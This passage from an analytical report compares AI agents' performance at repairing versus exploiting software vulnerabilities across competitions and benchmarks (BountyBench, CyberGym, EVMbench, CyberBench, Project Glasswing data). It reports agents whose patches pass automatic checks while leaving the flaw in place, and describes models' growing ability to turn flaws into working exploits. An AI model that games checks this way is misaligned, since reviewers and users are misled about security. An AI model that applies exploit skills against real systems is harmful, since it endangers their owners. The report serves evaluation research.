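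Some vulnerabilities were hard to repair even after a system had found them. Several teams detected seven flaws in Apache POI, a library for Microsoft Office files, but none repaired any of them.

The finalists also discovered flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025, DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches, all for Java code. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws, of which the teams patched 12 (48%). The teams patched 80% of the planted flaws they found, and a gap that large would be unlikely by chance. But the two groups of flaws come from different projects, so the comparison doesn't prove that real flaws are harder to repair. The patches counted are also the teams' own, and the maintainers may have fixed the flaws differently.

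### Wrong patches that pass the checks

Citing the competition analysis, Shen and colleagues write that 16% to 38% of the patches from Claude Code and Team Atlanta, the competition's winner, were wrong even though they passed every automatic check. The 16% and 38% figures measure different things.

The 38% figure is for Claude Code, which was not a finalist. Zhang and colleagues tested it separately, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and gave it the PoC and crash report for each of the 63 vulnerabilities. Over three runs, it patched 53 of them well enough to pass the build, the PoC and the functionality tests. Two reviewers then read the patches and found no correct one for 20 of the 53 (37.7%). A simpler agent built for security patches did worse, with no correct patch for 26 of 57 (45.6%). One faulty patch, for a path traversal flaw in an archive library, rewrote relative links as absolute ones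 when it only needed to check that they stayed inside the folder.

The 16% comes from Team Atlanta's 83.8% patch accuracy in the final. If that accuracy follows the competition's scoring rules, a patch also counts as inaccurate when it fails to build or when another patch already covers the same flaw. Some of the 16% may therefore have failed the automatic checks, and some may be good patches that weren't needed. The figure could also exclude wrong patches that no test caught. It doesn't show how many of the 43 credited repairs were wrong.

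Reviewing the patches took far more effort than generating them. The manual review took two person-weeks, while the two laboratory agents cost $341 in model use.

Newer agents do better on the same vulnerabilities. In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), members of the winning team, Team Atlanta, tested ten combinations of model and harness from February 2026. Each agent had up to three attempts per vulnerability and saw error messages after a failure. The team reviewed all 630 patches by hand. The best combinations repaired about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities (71%) and the weakest about 36 (57%), compared with 33 (52%) for Claude Code a year earlier. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between them mean little.

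Even so, the reviewers found that 145 of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong, or 20–40% depending on the combination. The most common fault was changing the program's normal behavior, followed by stopping the crash without fixing its cause. In a task based on Log4j, a widely used Java logging library, many agents restricted a dangerous lookup feature to certain protocols, when the correct repair was to disable it completely.

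Team Atlanta also collected patches from several agents and asked another agent to pick the one most likely to be correct. On vulnerabilities where at least one candidate was wrong, the selected patches beat those of any single agent for almost every number of candidates from three to ten. Three candidates worked best on average. A company without a verifier could use this method to recover some of the benefit of retries, although the selected patch may still be wrong.

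### Six recent vulnerabilities at Off-by-1 Labs

In August 2026, Off-by-1 Labs, a research unit of the password manager company 1Password, published a less encouraging study. It covered six vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. The researchers chose recent vulnerabilities, so that the fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data, and ones that required changes in several places to repair completely.

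The researchers ran GPT-5.5 at medium effort and Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort. For each vulnerability, they combined nine prompts with three set-ups and ran each combination 20 times per model, producing 6,480 patches. Some prompts deliberately contained wrong information about the cause or the repair. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model had apparently looked for the published fix, which left 6,080.

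1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the main results, and TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* breaks down the failures:

| Result | Share of patches (%) |
|---|---|
| Repaired, with nothing else broken | 26.0 |
| Repaired, but with unwanted changes in behaviour | 20.1 |
| At least one exploit path left open | 49.3 |
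| Repaired, but with a new vulnerability added | 2.3 |
| Not repaired, and with a new vulnerability added | 2.2 |

More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile. In Spring AI, for example, the models often filtered certain characters out of the user's input but left in place the unsafe code that evaluates it. An attacker might reach that code with different input. 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* counted only 17% of all patches as robust repairs.

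The effect of guidance is less certain than the August coverage suggested. TechRadar reported that the models succeeded 65% of the time with good guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. The laboratory revised its study on 26 October and now gives 31% and 15%. It doesn't explain in its summary why the success rate with good guidance fell by about half. Wrong guidance still appears to hurt performance, but the 65% figure is no longer suitable to cite.

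flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, also points out problems with the grading that can be checked in the August paper. The two models graded the patches, including their own, and their grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. The graders also used the Linux maintainers' first fix as the correct answer, but that fix contained a bug, which the maintainers corrected in their next change. The same bug appeared in 248 patches, and the graders caught it in 24. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches with a new vulnerability from 4.5% to as much as 8%.

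These particular errors made the AI models look better, although the blog post treats the study as unfair to them. It is unknown whether the remaining grading errors helped or hurt the models. The post's stronger criticism is that the study lacks a human baseline. The kernel maintainers also got their first fix wrong, so the study can't show that people would have done better.

The thousands of attempts also cover only six vulnerabilities. The laboratory reports that results varied widely between these six, so another six could give a very different average. Opus 4.8 solved 56.8% of PatchBench's tasks under that benchmark's full set of checks. The lower figure here may come from harder repairs, misleading prompts, the graders or some combination of these. 1Password also acknowledges that its cost limits and default settings may have reduced the models' performance.

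An attempt cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including the agent's own validation. At a 26% success rate, a clean repair would cost roughly $8 to $11 in model use, not counting the cost of distinguishing it from failed attempts.

### CodeMender and Google's own code

Google uses an agent called CodeMender to find and repair vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind (2025) says human reviewers see only patches that have passed automatic checks of the repair, the program's behaviour and the coding style. Dataconomy (2025) reported that the project had submitted 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, but this count doesn't show how many were accepted unchanged.

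Popa and Flynn (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* that CodeMender was in use on Chrome, Android, Google Cloud and other products by July 2026. They also report that Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 confirmed issues in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, compared with 36 for Claude Opus 4.6. They give no matching figure for repairs.

Google makes its strongest claim about repair for a later model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which it offers only to trusted defenders. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* states that the model produced 2.6 times more correct patches for Chrome vulnerabilities than the best commercial models. It doesn't give the number of vulnerabilities, name the other models or explain who judged the patches. The ratio could mean 13 correct patches against 5, or 260 against 100.

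In the same announcement, the model scores 47.2% on CWE-bench, just below a leading competitor's 47.8%. If both results are right, two models with nearly equal benchmark scores can differ greatly on one company's code. Google may have tuned its model to code like Chrome's, or the comparison may have involved different competitors. Newer competitors may also have refused some of the patching tasks, which would have lowered their counts. Popa and Flynn left those models out of one test of finding flaws because the models' safety filters blocked the tasks. Google's announcement doesn't provide enough information to choose between these explanations.

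### Project Glasswing and the backlog of repairs

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations use the model Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. In October, Anthropic announced that members would move to a broader access programme (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

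Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes running totals of the vulnerabilities it has reported to maintainers, which are a small part of what its models have flagged. Openwall (2026) preserves the May figures, and the Anthropic (2026) dashboard gives those for November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
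| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share repaired doubled, but the backlog tripled. Over these 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 149 vulnerabilities a week and maintainers repaired about 23.

Triage is a bottleneck even before reports reach maintainers. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits the pace of disclosure. It also sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without an independent check.

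The repair rate therefore depends heavily on the denominator. VulnCheck (2026), a security company, examined Anthropic's public ledger five months into the project and calculated that maintainers had fixed 0.8% of the findings. But most of those findings had never reached a maintainer, so the percentage mainly reflects slow triage. The 12.4% in the table is a better measure of repair, though it probably understates the rate for genuine vulnerabilities. Some of the unchecked reports may be false alarms, maintainers may decide not to fix some harmless bugs, and many reports are recent.

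Maintainers seem to be short of time. In its May update, quoted by longform.social, Anthropic acknowledged that maintainers also face a flood of poor AI-written bug reports and that some had asked it to slow down. *Project Glasswing Update* (Askayo, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that a serious bug takes about two weeks on average to patch, yet only 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported by then had a patch. If the average covers only finished repairs, it leaves out the bugs still waiting, and a newly reported bug will probably take longer than two weeks.

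Repairs lag behind discoveries in these figures, but this doesn't show that AI models are bad at repair. DARPA's final counted a vulnerability as repaired once a system's patch passed the tests, while Anthropic's count requires maintainers to have released a fix, whoever wrote it. The drop in the repair rate, from 80% of the planted flaws that were found to 12.4% of the reported ones, therefore partly reflects the human work needed to release a fix. Anthropic's totals are also self-reported, although outsiders can check some of them against maintainers' public advisories.

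Better repair agents could shorten the wait if their patches needed little correction. In Team Atlanta's tests, a fifth or more of passing patches were wrong, so an expert still has to review each one. Some groups supply that expertise along with the patch. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (June 2026) reported that maintainers had merged 37 of the security firm's contributions. The figure is also self-reported and includes new tests and features as well as security fixes.

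### From a released fix to an installed one

Anthropic warns that a fix it counts as released may not be widely installed. The usual disclosure rules give users time to update before attackers learn how the flaw works. According to Anthropic's May update, researchers normally publish the details of a vulnerability 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that happens sooner.

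In open-source software, however, the patch is usually public, and an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the vulnerability. Operators who delay updating may therefore be in more danger after the patch is released than before. In the Apache case, attacks began at least six weeks before the US government's deadline for updating.

DARPA's results and Anthropic's dashboard can show that a system wrote a patch or that a project released one. They don't include a count of installed fixes, so they can't show how many running servers the patches made safer.

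## Testing attack and repair on the same vulnerabilities

Comparing a model's repair score with its score on a separate attack benchmark reveals very little. GLM 5.3 came last on CWE-bench with 42.0%. It did much better on *CyberGym* (2025), an attack benchmark in which an agent receives vulnerable code and a description of the flaw and has to write a PoC. In the run that *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) examined, GLM 5.3 passed at least 1,052 of the 1,507 tasks, or about 70%. This doesn't mean that GLM 5.3 is better at attack than at repair, because CyberGym consists mostly of memory errors found by fuzzing, while CWE-bench covers many more types of flaw and doesn't describe them to the agent.

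A paired benchmark tests attack and repair on the same flaws in the same code, ideally with the same harness. With the file server, for example, one task would be to fetch a file from outside the shared folder, and the other would be to fix all three handlers. Confusing code would make both tasks harder, so a gap between the two scores better reflects the difference between attack and repair. But the designers still decide how much to tell the agent about the flaw in each task and how strictly to grade the result. Those decisions account for much of the gap in the benchmarks below.

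### BountyBench

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, set up 25 open-source systems containing 40 vulnerabilities. Each had earned its finder a reward, or bounty, of between $10 and $30,485. There are three tasks for each vulnerability:

- **Detect.** The agent gets the code and the running software. It must find a flaw and write an attack that works on the vulnerable version but fails on a repaired one.
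- **Exploit.** The agent also gets the bug report and a script that checks for the intended result, and it must carry out the reported attack.
- **Patch.** The agent gets details of the flaw and must stop the attack without breaking the software.

One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where any user could delete another organisation's project. The Exploit task is to delete a particular project using an account that doesn't own it. The Patch task is to make the software check who owns a project before deleting it.

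The team tested eight agents in May 2025, with up to three attempts per task. The custom agents all used one simple harness that the team built. Much better models have since replaced all the ones tested, so the differences between columns are now more useful than the scores themselves.

| Agent | Detect (%) | Exploit (%) | Patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0 | 57.5 | 87.5 |
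| Codex with o3 | 12.5 | 47.5 | 90.0 |
| Codex with o4-mini | 5.0 | 32.5 | 90.0 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0 | 67.5 | 60.0 |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 40.0 | 45.0 |
| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5 | 37.5 | 50.0 |
| Custom agent with o3 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 35.0 |

On average, the coding agents (Claude Code and Codex) repaired 89% of the vulnerabilities and exploited 46%, while the custom agents averaged 48% on both tasks. The coding agents therefore outperformed the custom agents only at repair.

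The harness explains much of this, as results from the two models that ran in both kinds show. OpenAI's o3 repaired 35.0% of the vulnerabilities in the custom harness and 90.0% in Codex, while its exploit rate rose only from 37.5% to 47.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 60.0% in the custom harness and 87.5% in Claude Code, while its exploit rate fell from 67.5% to 57.5%. With 40 tasks, the standard error of a score can reach 8 points, so the changes in exploit rate may be due to chance, but the change in o3's repair rate is much too large for chance to explain.

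Zhang and colleagues point to the editing tools. Codex has a command that applies a change in a fixed format and reports what went wrong if it fails. The custom agents had to edit files with ordinary shell commands, and in one case GPT-4.1 repeatedly failed to apply its own patch. The custom harness also stopped after 50 model calls and limited the input to 8,192 tokens, probably less than a thousand lines of code. The coding agents had neither limit, so the experiment can't show whether the tools or the limits mattered more.

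Grading matters too. The team recorded separately how many patches stopped the exploit and how many of those also kept the software working:

| Agents | Exploit succeeded (%) | Patch stopped the exploit (%) | Patch also kept the software working (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three coding agents, average | 45.8 | 98.3 | 89.2 |
| Five custom agents, average | 47.5 | 71.5 | 48.0 |

Without the functionality tests, the custom agents would also look much better at repair than at attack. A stricter verifier, however, could shrink the gap between the coding agents' repair and exploit rates. In the competition analysis from the previous section, reviewers found no correct patch for 38% of the vulnerabilities that Claude Code, also with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, seemed to have repaired. If the same share of its BountyBench repairs were wrong, its repair rate would fall from 87.5% to about 54%, slightly below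 its exploit rate. This estimate is rough because the competition used C and Java projects and different tests.

Refusals explain little of the gap here. The Codex agents refused 14.1% (o3) and 11.2% (o4-mini) of the time, compared with 0.37% for the custom agent with o3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompts caused the difference. Codex's own prompt includes an instruction to be safe, while the custom prompt presents the model as a security expert looking for bounties. But Claude Code never refused, and its repair score was still 30 points higher than its exploit score. Codex also had three attempts at each task, and its refusals didn't seem to depend on the vulnerability. If refusals were independent, a rate of 14.1% would block all three attempts on about 0.3% of tasks. The refusal rate for Exploit alone may have been higher, but it would have to be very high to explain a gap of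 42.5 points.

BountyBench also adds up the rewards for completed tasks, which came to $69,508 for Patch and $9,700 for Detect across all eight agents. These totals depend heavily on a few vulnerabilities, so the success rates are a better basis for comparing agents. For instance, GPT-4.1's patches earned $4,420, but it missed another $7,621 because one patch that stopped the exploit failed a single functionality test out of more than 130.

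### Crashes and patches in C and C++

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEC-bench*, paired the two tasks on 200 CVEs in C and C++ projects. Their best results, in June 2025, were 34.0% for repair and 18.0% for writing a PoC. They also compared three models in three harnesses on 80 of the vulnerabilities. Each cell gives the repair rate followed by the PoC rate, in percent:

| Model | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Aider |
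|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.8 / 12.5 | 31.2 / 8.8 | 20.0 / 1.2 |
| o3-mini | 31.2 / 10.0 | 12.5 / 5.0 | 17.5 / 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 3.8 | 15.0 / 2.5 | 11.2 / 0.0 |

All nine combinations scored higher on repair than on attack. With SWE-agent, the three models ranked in the same order on both tasks. That order is uncertain because when Lee and colleagues repeated a test of SWE-agent with o3-mini five times, the results averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 7.9 points.

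They attribute the low PoC scores to the task's difficulty, since triggering a memory error often requires an input that is correct down to the byte. But the repair task was also easier by design. The agent received a working PoC, and its patch passed if the project compiled and the PoC no longer caused a sanitizer error. Nobody tested whether the patched software still worked. A PoC, by contrast, had to cause the right type of error in the right place.

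Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, added functionality tests and a much larger set of tasks. Their 920 vulnerabilities come from 139 projects that use OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. In the repair-only task, the agent gets the original PoC and the crash log. In the end-to-end task, it gets only the code and the tools to build it. It must find a flaw, write an input that crashes the program, and then repair the flaw. These are the results from June 2026:

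| Model and harness | Repair only (%) | Crash found (%) | Crash found and repaired (%) | Original flaw also repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 87.1 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 22.2 |
| Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 84.1 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 83.0 | 47.4 | 43.8 | 20.5 |
| Opus 4.6, Claude Code, no cost limit | 85.8 | 66.3 | 62.6 | 26.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that discovery is the main obstacle. The table supports this, because agents that found a crash went on to repair 92–97% of those flaws. Finding a flaw takes a much larger search than repairing one, since half of the projects have more than 613,000 lines of code. In the repair-only task, the crash log usually points close to the lines changed by the official fix, which number seven or fewer in half of the cases.

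The comparison still doesn't isolate attack from repair, because the two tasks differ in both the goal and the information provided, and often in the vulnerability too. An agent in the end-to-end task can succeed with any flaw it finds, and fewer than half of the successful patches also stopped the original crash. A fairer test would give both agents the same description of the same flaw. CyberGym gives the attacker such a description, which may be one reason GLM 5.3 did so well on it.

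Money affects the attack score much more than the repair score. Each run was limited to $10 and 90 minutes. Removing the cost limit raised Opus 4.6's repair score by 1.7 points and its crash-finding score by 26.6 points. Opus 4.6 scores much lower than GPT-5.4 at finding crashes with $10 per task, but almost catches up without the cost limit.

The repair scores may also be too high, because Shi and colleagues counted as successful some patches that added a check at the crash site but left the underlying flaw in place. They say these were a small fraction of the patches, though such patches were common in PatchBench.

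### Smart contracts

Attack scores are higher than repair scores on EVMbench, which covers smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. OpenAI built it with the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) counts 117 vulnerabilities from 40 audits, though other publications count 120. In the Detect task, agents report the flaws they find. In Patch, they repair the contracts, which must then pass tests of normal use and resist an exploit. In Exploit, they have to drain money from contracts on a private test blockchain.

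In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on Exploit. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, the same model repaired 41.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Detect score, at 45.6%.

OpenAI attributes the high Exploit score to the task's clear goal, since an agent can keep trying until it has the money. In Patch, the agent has to remove a subtle flaw and keep everything else working. This explanation is plausible, but the two scores don't cover the same flaws. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) note in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that the Exploit tasks are a curated subset. They also left Patch out of their own tests because EVMbench's data suggested that most of its difficulty lay in finding the flaw. Hints help attackers too, raising an agent's Exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7% in one EVMbench experiment.

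Some of the vulnerabilities may not be real. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed the part of the dataset that models were least likely to have seen in training. It says nobody can exploit at least four of the flaws listed there as high severity. One of them supposedly lets an attacker cancel the same order twice to get two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the contract blocks cancellation of an order without one. An agent that correctly left such a flaw out of its report would lose marks in Detect.

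Four mistakes would be about 3% of the dataset, and OpenZeppelin didn't review all of it. The company blames the poor quality of public security data, but all four flaws come from Tempo, a blockchain project whose own audit process supplied some of EVMbench's tasks. Most of the other flaws come from public contests, so their error rate may differ. OpenZeppelin also announced work on its own AI security tools, which gives it an interest in how people judge such tools.

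Peng and colleagues then tried a harder version of the attack task. They collected 22 real thefts that happened after the release of every model they tested, and recreated each blockchain as it was just before the theft. To succeed, an agent had to make a profit. Five agents tried each theft once, and all 110 attempts failed. In the separate Detect test, however, the best agent found 65% of the flaws.

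This is good evidence that finding a flaw in a smart contract is not enough to exploit it, but it doesn't prove that the models of March 2026 were incapable of such attacks. An agent with a 13% chance of success on each one would still fail all 22 about 5% of the time. Newer models may also do better.

The model rankings also varied between tasks and between sets of tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro came fourth in Detect but tenth in Exploit, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Exploit in the new tests, where GPT-5.3-Codex had led in OpenAI's. Switching from a vendor's harness to the open-source OpenCode raised the score in five of six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5.0 points.

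### What counts as an attack

The attack tasks in these benchmarks range from causing a crash to stealing money. The table arranges them roughly by how close each comes to a real attack:

| What the agent must do | Benchmark | A published result |
|---|---|---|
| Crash a program, given a description of the flaw | CyberGym | At least 70%, GLM 5.3, November 2026 |
| Find a flaw and crash the program, with no description | CyberGym-E2E | 67.9%, GPT-5.4, June 2026 |
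| Carry out an attack from a bug report | BountyBench | 67.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, May 2025 |
| Drain money from a contract on a test blockchain | EVMbench | 71.0%, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 |
| Make a profit from a contract in its real state before a theft | Peng and colleagues | 0 of 110 attempts, five agents, March 2026 |

The similar results in the first four rows don't show that the tasks are equally difficult, because they involve different software, models and amounts of help. The first two rows require only a crash, not an exploit, so they leave out the work of turning a memory error into something useful to an attacker. BountyBench requires a real effect, such as deleting another user's project, but the bug report already explains how to achieve it.

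Even the simplest of these tasks is hard to grade. CyberGym accepts an input if it crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. Ding and Wu checked all 1,507 tasks and found inconsistent materials in 338 of them (22.4%). In 110 of those, the description and the patch concern a different flaw from the one in the reference crash report. Even in tasks with no such inconsistency, 3.7% of GLM 5.3's passing inputs (39 of 1,052) triggered the wrong flaw. A successful crash therefore proves the program has a flaw, but not always the intended one. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of bug hunting in large, critical software, addresses this by having a language model judge whether each crash comes from the target vulnerability.

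According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), CyberGym also lets agents submit trial inputs, see how the program crashes and improve the next input before committing to an attack. The PatchEval results showed that repair agents benefit from feedback too. If a paired benchmark gives feedback to only one side, the gap between the attack and repair scores partly measures the value of that feedback.

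### Refusals in newer models

Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) tests newer models in a single harness. The version of 5 November has 60 PoC tasks and 56 repair tasks, based on OSS-Fuzz crashes from after the period CyberGym covers. In the PoC tasks, the agent gets the code and the program it must crash, but no description of the flaw. In the repair tasks, it gets the original PoC and the crash report. A patch must stop the crash and behave like the maintainers' version on hidden inputs, a stricter check than SEC-bench's.

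Wonder had the highest overall score, 80.36%, followed by GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon at about 78% each. GPT-6 Astra came 45th of 48 with 41.07%, although it was fourth on CWE-bench, within 3 points of the leader.

Refusals are the most likely reason. Vals AI counts a refused task as a failure, and Astra spent only about four minutes on each test, while most models spent more than ten. Its score also fits a model that repairs well and never produces a PoC. The overall scores match the average of the pass rates on the two kinds of task, and 46 repairs out of 56 with no PoCs would give exactly 41.07%:

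(0/60 + 46/56) / 2 = 41.07%

Other combinations give the same figure, such as 15 PoCs and 32 repairs. But all six of the lowest-ranked models have overall scores consistent with zero PoCs, which is unlikely to be a coincidence because only about one in 15 possible scores is. The six didn't necessarily all refuse, since Nemotron 3.5 Lightning spent about 51 minutes on each test and may just have failed.

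If this reading is right, Astra repaired about 82% of the vulnerabilities and attacked none. The difference would come from OpenAI's restrictions and would not show whether the model can write a PoC. Claude Opus 5.5 shows a similar effect. It scored 55.36%, while an entry labelled "Claude Opus 5.5 (CVP)", probably a version with fewer restrictions on security work, scored 74.58%. Refusals had little effect on the gap between attack and repair in BountyBench, but they can account for most of it among the newest models.

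### Do good repairers also attack well?

A rank correlation measures whether the models that do better at repair also tend to do better at attack. It runs from −1, when the two rankings are exact opposites, to 1, when they are the same. The calculation needs at least five models in a comparable set-up to be worth doing, and BountyBench's five custom agents just meet that condition. They had the same harness, the same limits and the same 40 vulnerabilities. In the table, rank 1 is the lowest score, and tied agents share the average of their ranks:

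| Model in the custom agent | Exploit (%) | Exploit rank | Patch (%) | Patch rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 37.5 | 1.5 | 35.0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.5 | 1.5 | 50.0 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.0 | 3 | 45.0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.0 | 4 | 50.0 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.5 | 5 | 60.0 | 5 |

The average rank is 3. If x is an agent's exploit rank and y its patch rank, the correlation is

ρ = Σ(x − 3)(y − 3) / √(Σ(x − 3)² × Σ(y − 3)²) = 6.75 / √(9.5 × 9.5) ≈ 0.71

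This suggests that the agents that were better at repair were also better at attack, but the evidence is weak. Shuffling the repair scores at random among the five agents would produce a correlation at least this high 10% of the time. Leaving out Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowers the correlation to 0.39. With five agents and no ties, only identical or exactly opposite rankings would be significant in a two-sided test at the usual 5% level.

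Adding the three coding agents lowers the correlation to 0.13, because they repaired far more vulnerabilities without exploiting more. That figure reflects differences between harnesses as well as between models, so it isn't a good estimate of how the two skills are related.

CyberGym-E2E has the same problem. On its first 615 tasks, Shi and colleagues tested five combinations of four models and four harnesses:

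| Model and harness | Repair only (%) | Crash found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 82.3 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 77.6 | 29.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 77.4 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet 4.5, OpenHands | 68.9 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Codex | 58.5 | 30.2 |

The rank correlation between repair and crash-finding is −0.10, but it rises to 0.80 without GPT-5.2-Codex, which came last at repair and first at finding crashes. The cost limit also distorts the order, since it ended more than half of Opus 4.5's runs early.

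The other benchmarks don't fill the gap. SEC-bench tested only three models per harness, and Peng and colleagues didn't test repair. CyberBench has the best design, with one harness and dozens of models, but its overall scores combine PoC generation and repair. Even a correlation between the separate scores would partly reflect which companies block attack requests. The comparison would need to exclude models that refuse, or use versions without the restrictions.

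A correlation across models also can't show whether an agent attacks and repairs the same vulnerabilities. The custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 27 of BountyBench's 40 vulnerabilities and repaired 24. It could have done both for as few as 11 or as many as all 24 that it repaired. If the two results were unrelated, the overlap would be about 16. Zhang and colleagues have published their run logs, so anyone could count the actual overlap for each agent.

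## What a repair score can and cannot say about help to attackers

The paired benchmarks in the previous section show that an agent can be much better at one of repair and attack than at the other. But most people who judge a model will have only its repair score. How much they can infer from it about help to attackers depends on which skills repair and attack share.

### Shared and separate skills

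| Skill | What it involves | Repair | Attack | Needed for a pass on CWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code | The agent works out what unfamiliar software does. | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Finding the flaw | The agent notices where an outsider could break the software's security. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reproducing it | The agent triggers the flaw to confirm that it is real. | Helpful | Yes | No |
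| Completeness | The agent closes every place where the flaw occurs. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Preserving function | The agent keeps ordinary use working. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gaining control | The agent turns the flaw into access to data or to the machine. | No | Yes | No |
| Chaining steps | The agent combines several successes into one operation. | No | Often | No |
| Acting on live systems | The agent copes with systems that change and defenders who respond. | No | Yes | No |

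Repair benchmarks don't test the last three skills, and at least the first of these can improve quickly. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway in another 29 attempts.

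The same researchers also ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control of what the program does next). Opus 4.6 produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes in grades 1 and 2, one in grade 3 and none above that. Mythos Preview produced 595 in grades 1 and 2 and ten in grade 5. Counting crashes without grading them would have shown that they slightly more than doubled, but would have missed the more dangerous change, which was the rise from no cases of full control to ten.

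Even Mythos Preview couldn't exploit everything it found. Carlini and colleagues think a 16-year-old flaw it discovered in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, would be hard to turn into a working attack. The model also found a memory error in software that runs virtual machines, but failed when it tried to write an exploit for it.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was more concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack, and combine those into a complete attack, than about its ability to find complex flaws.

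Results from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) show how much harder a complete attack can be than its parts. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level tasks, which each test a narrow skill. It completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in two of ten attempts.

### One against all

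Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call defence the harder problem because an attacker needs only one vulnerability, while a defender must find and fix them all. A simple model shows how large this difference can be. Suppose a program has k flawed sites, and an agent finds each one with probability d, independently of the others. Then

P(an attacker finds at least one) = 1 − (1 − d)^k

P(a defender finds all of them) = d^k

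With three sites and d = 0.6, the attacker misses all three with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, and so finds at least one with probability 0.936. The defender finds all three with probability 0.6³ = 0.216.

| Flawed sites (k) | Chance of finding each (d) | Attacker finds at least one | Defender finds all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.936 | 0.216 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9999 | 0.006 |
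| 1 | 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.729 |
| 10 | 0.9 | More than 0.9999 | 0.349 |

Raising d from 0.6 to 0.9 more than triples the defender's chance with three sites, but it barely changes the attacker's, which was already high. Models' repair scores can therefore differ far more than their chances of finding a way in. CWE-bench's top and bottom agents scored 67.1% and 42.0%. If every task had three sites and every failure came from missing one, these scores would imply d = 0.88 and d = 0.75. An attacker would then find at least one site 99.8% of the time with the top agent and 98.4% with the bottom one. This is only an illustration, because the actual numbers of sites are unpublished.

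The model makes several assumptions:

- The attacker and the defender search equally well, with the same information, and each searches once.
- All the sites are equally hard to find.
- Any site will do for the attacker.
- The defender correctly repairs every site found.
- Finding one site doesn't affect the chance of finding another.

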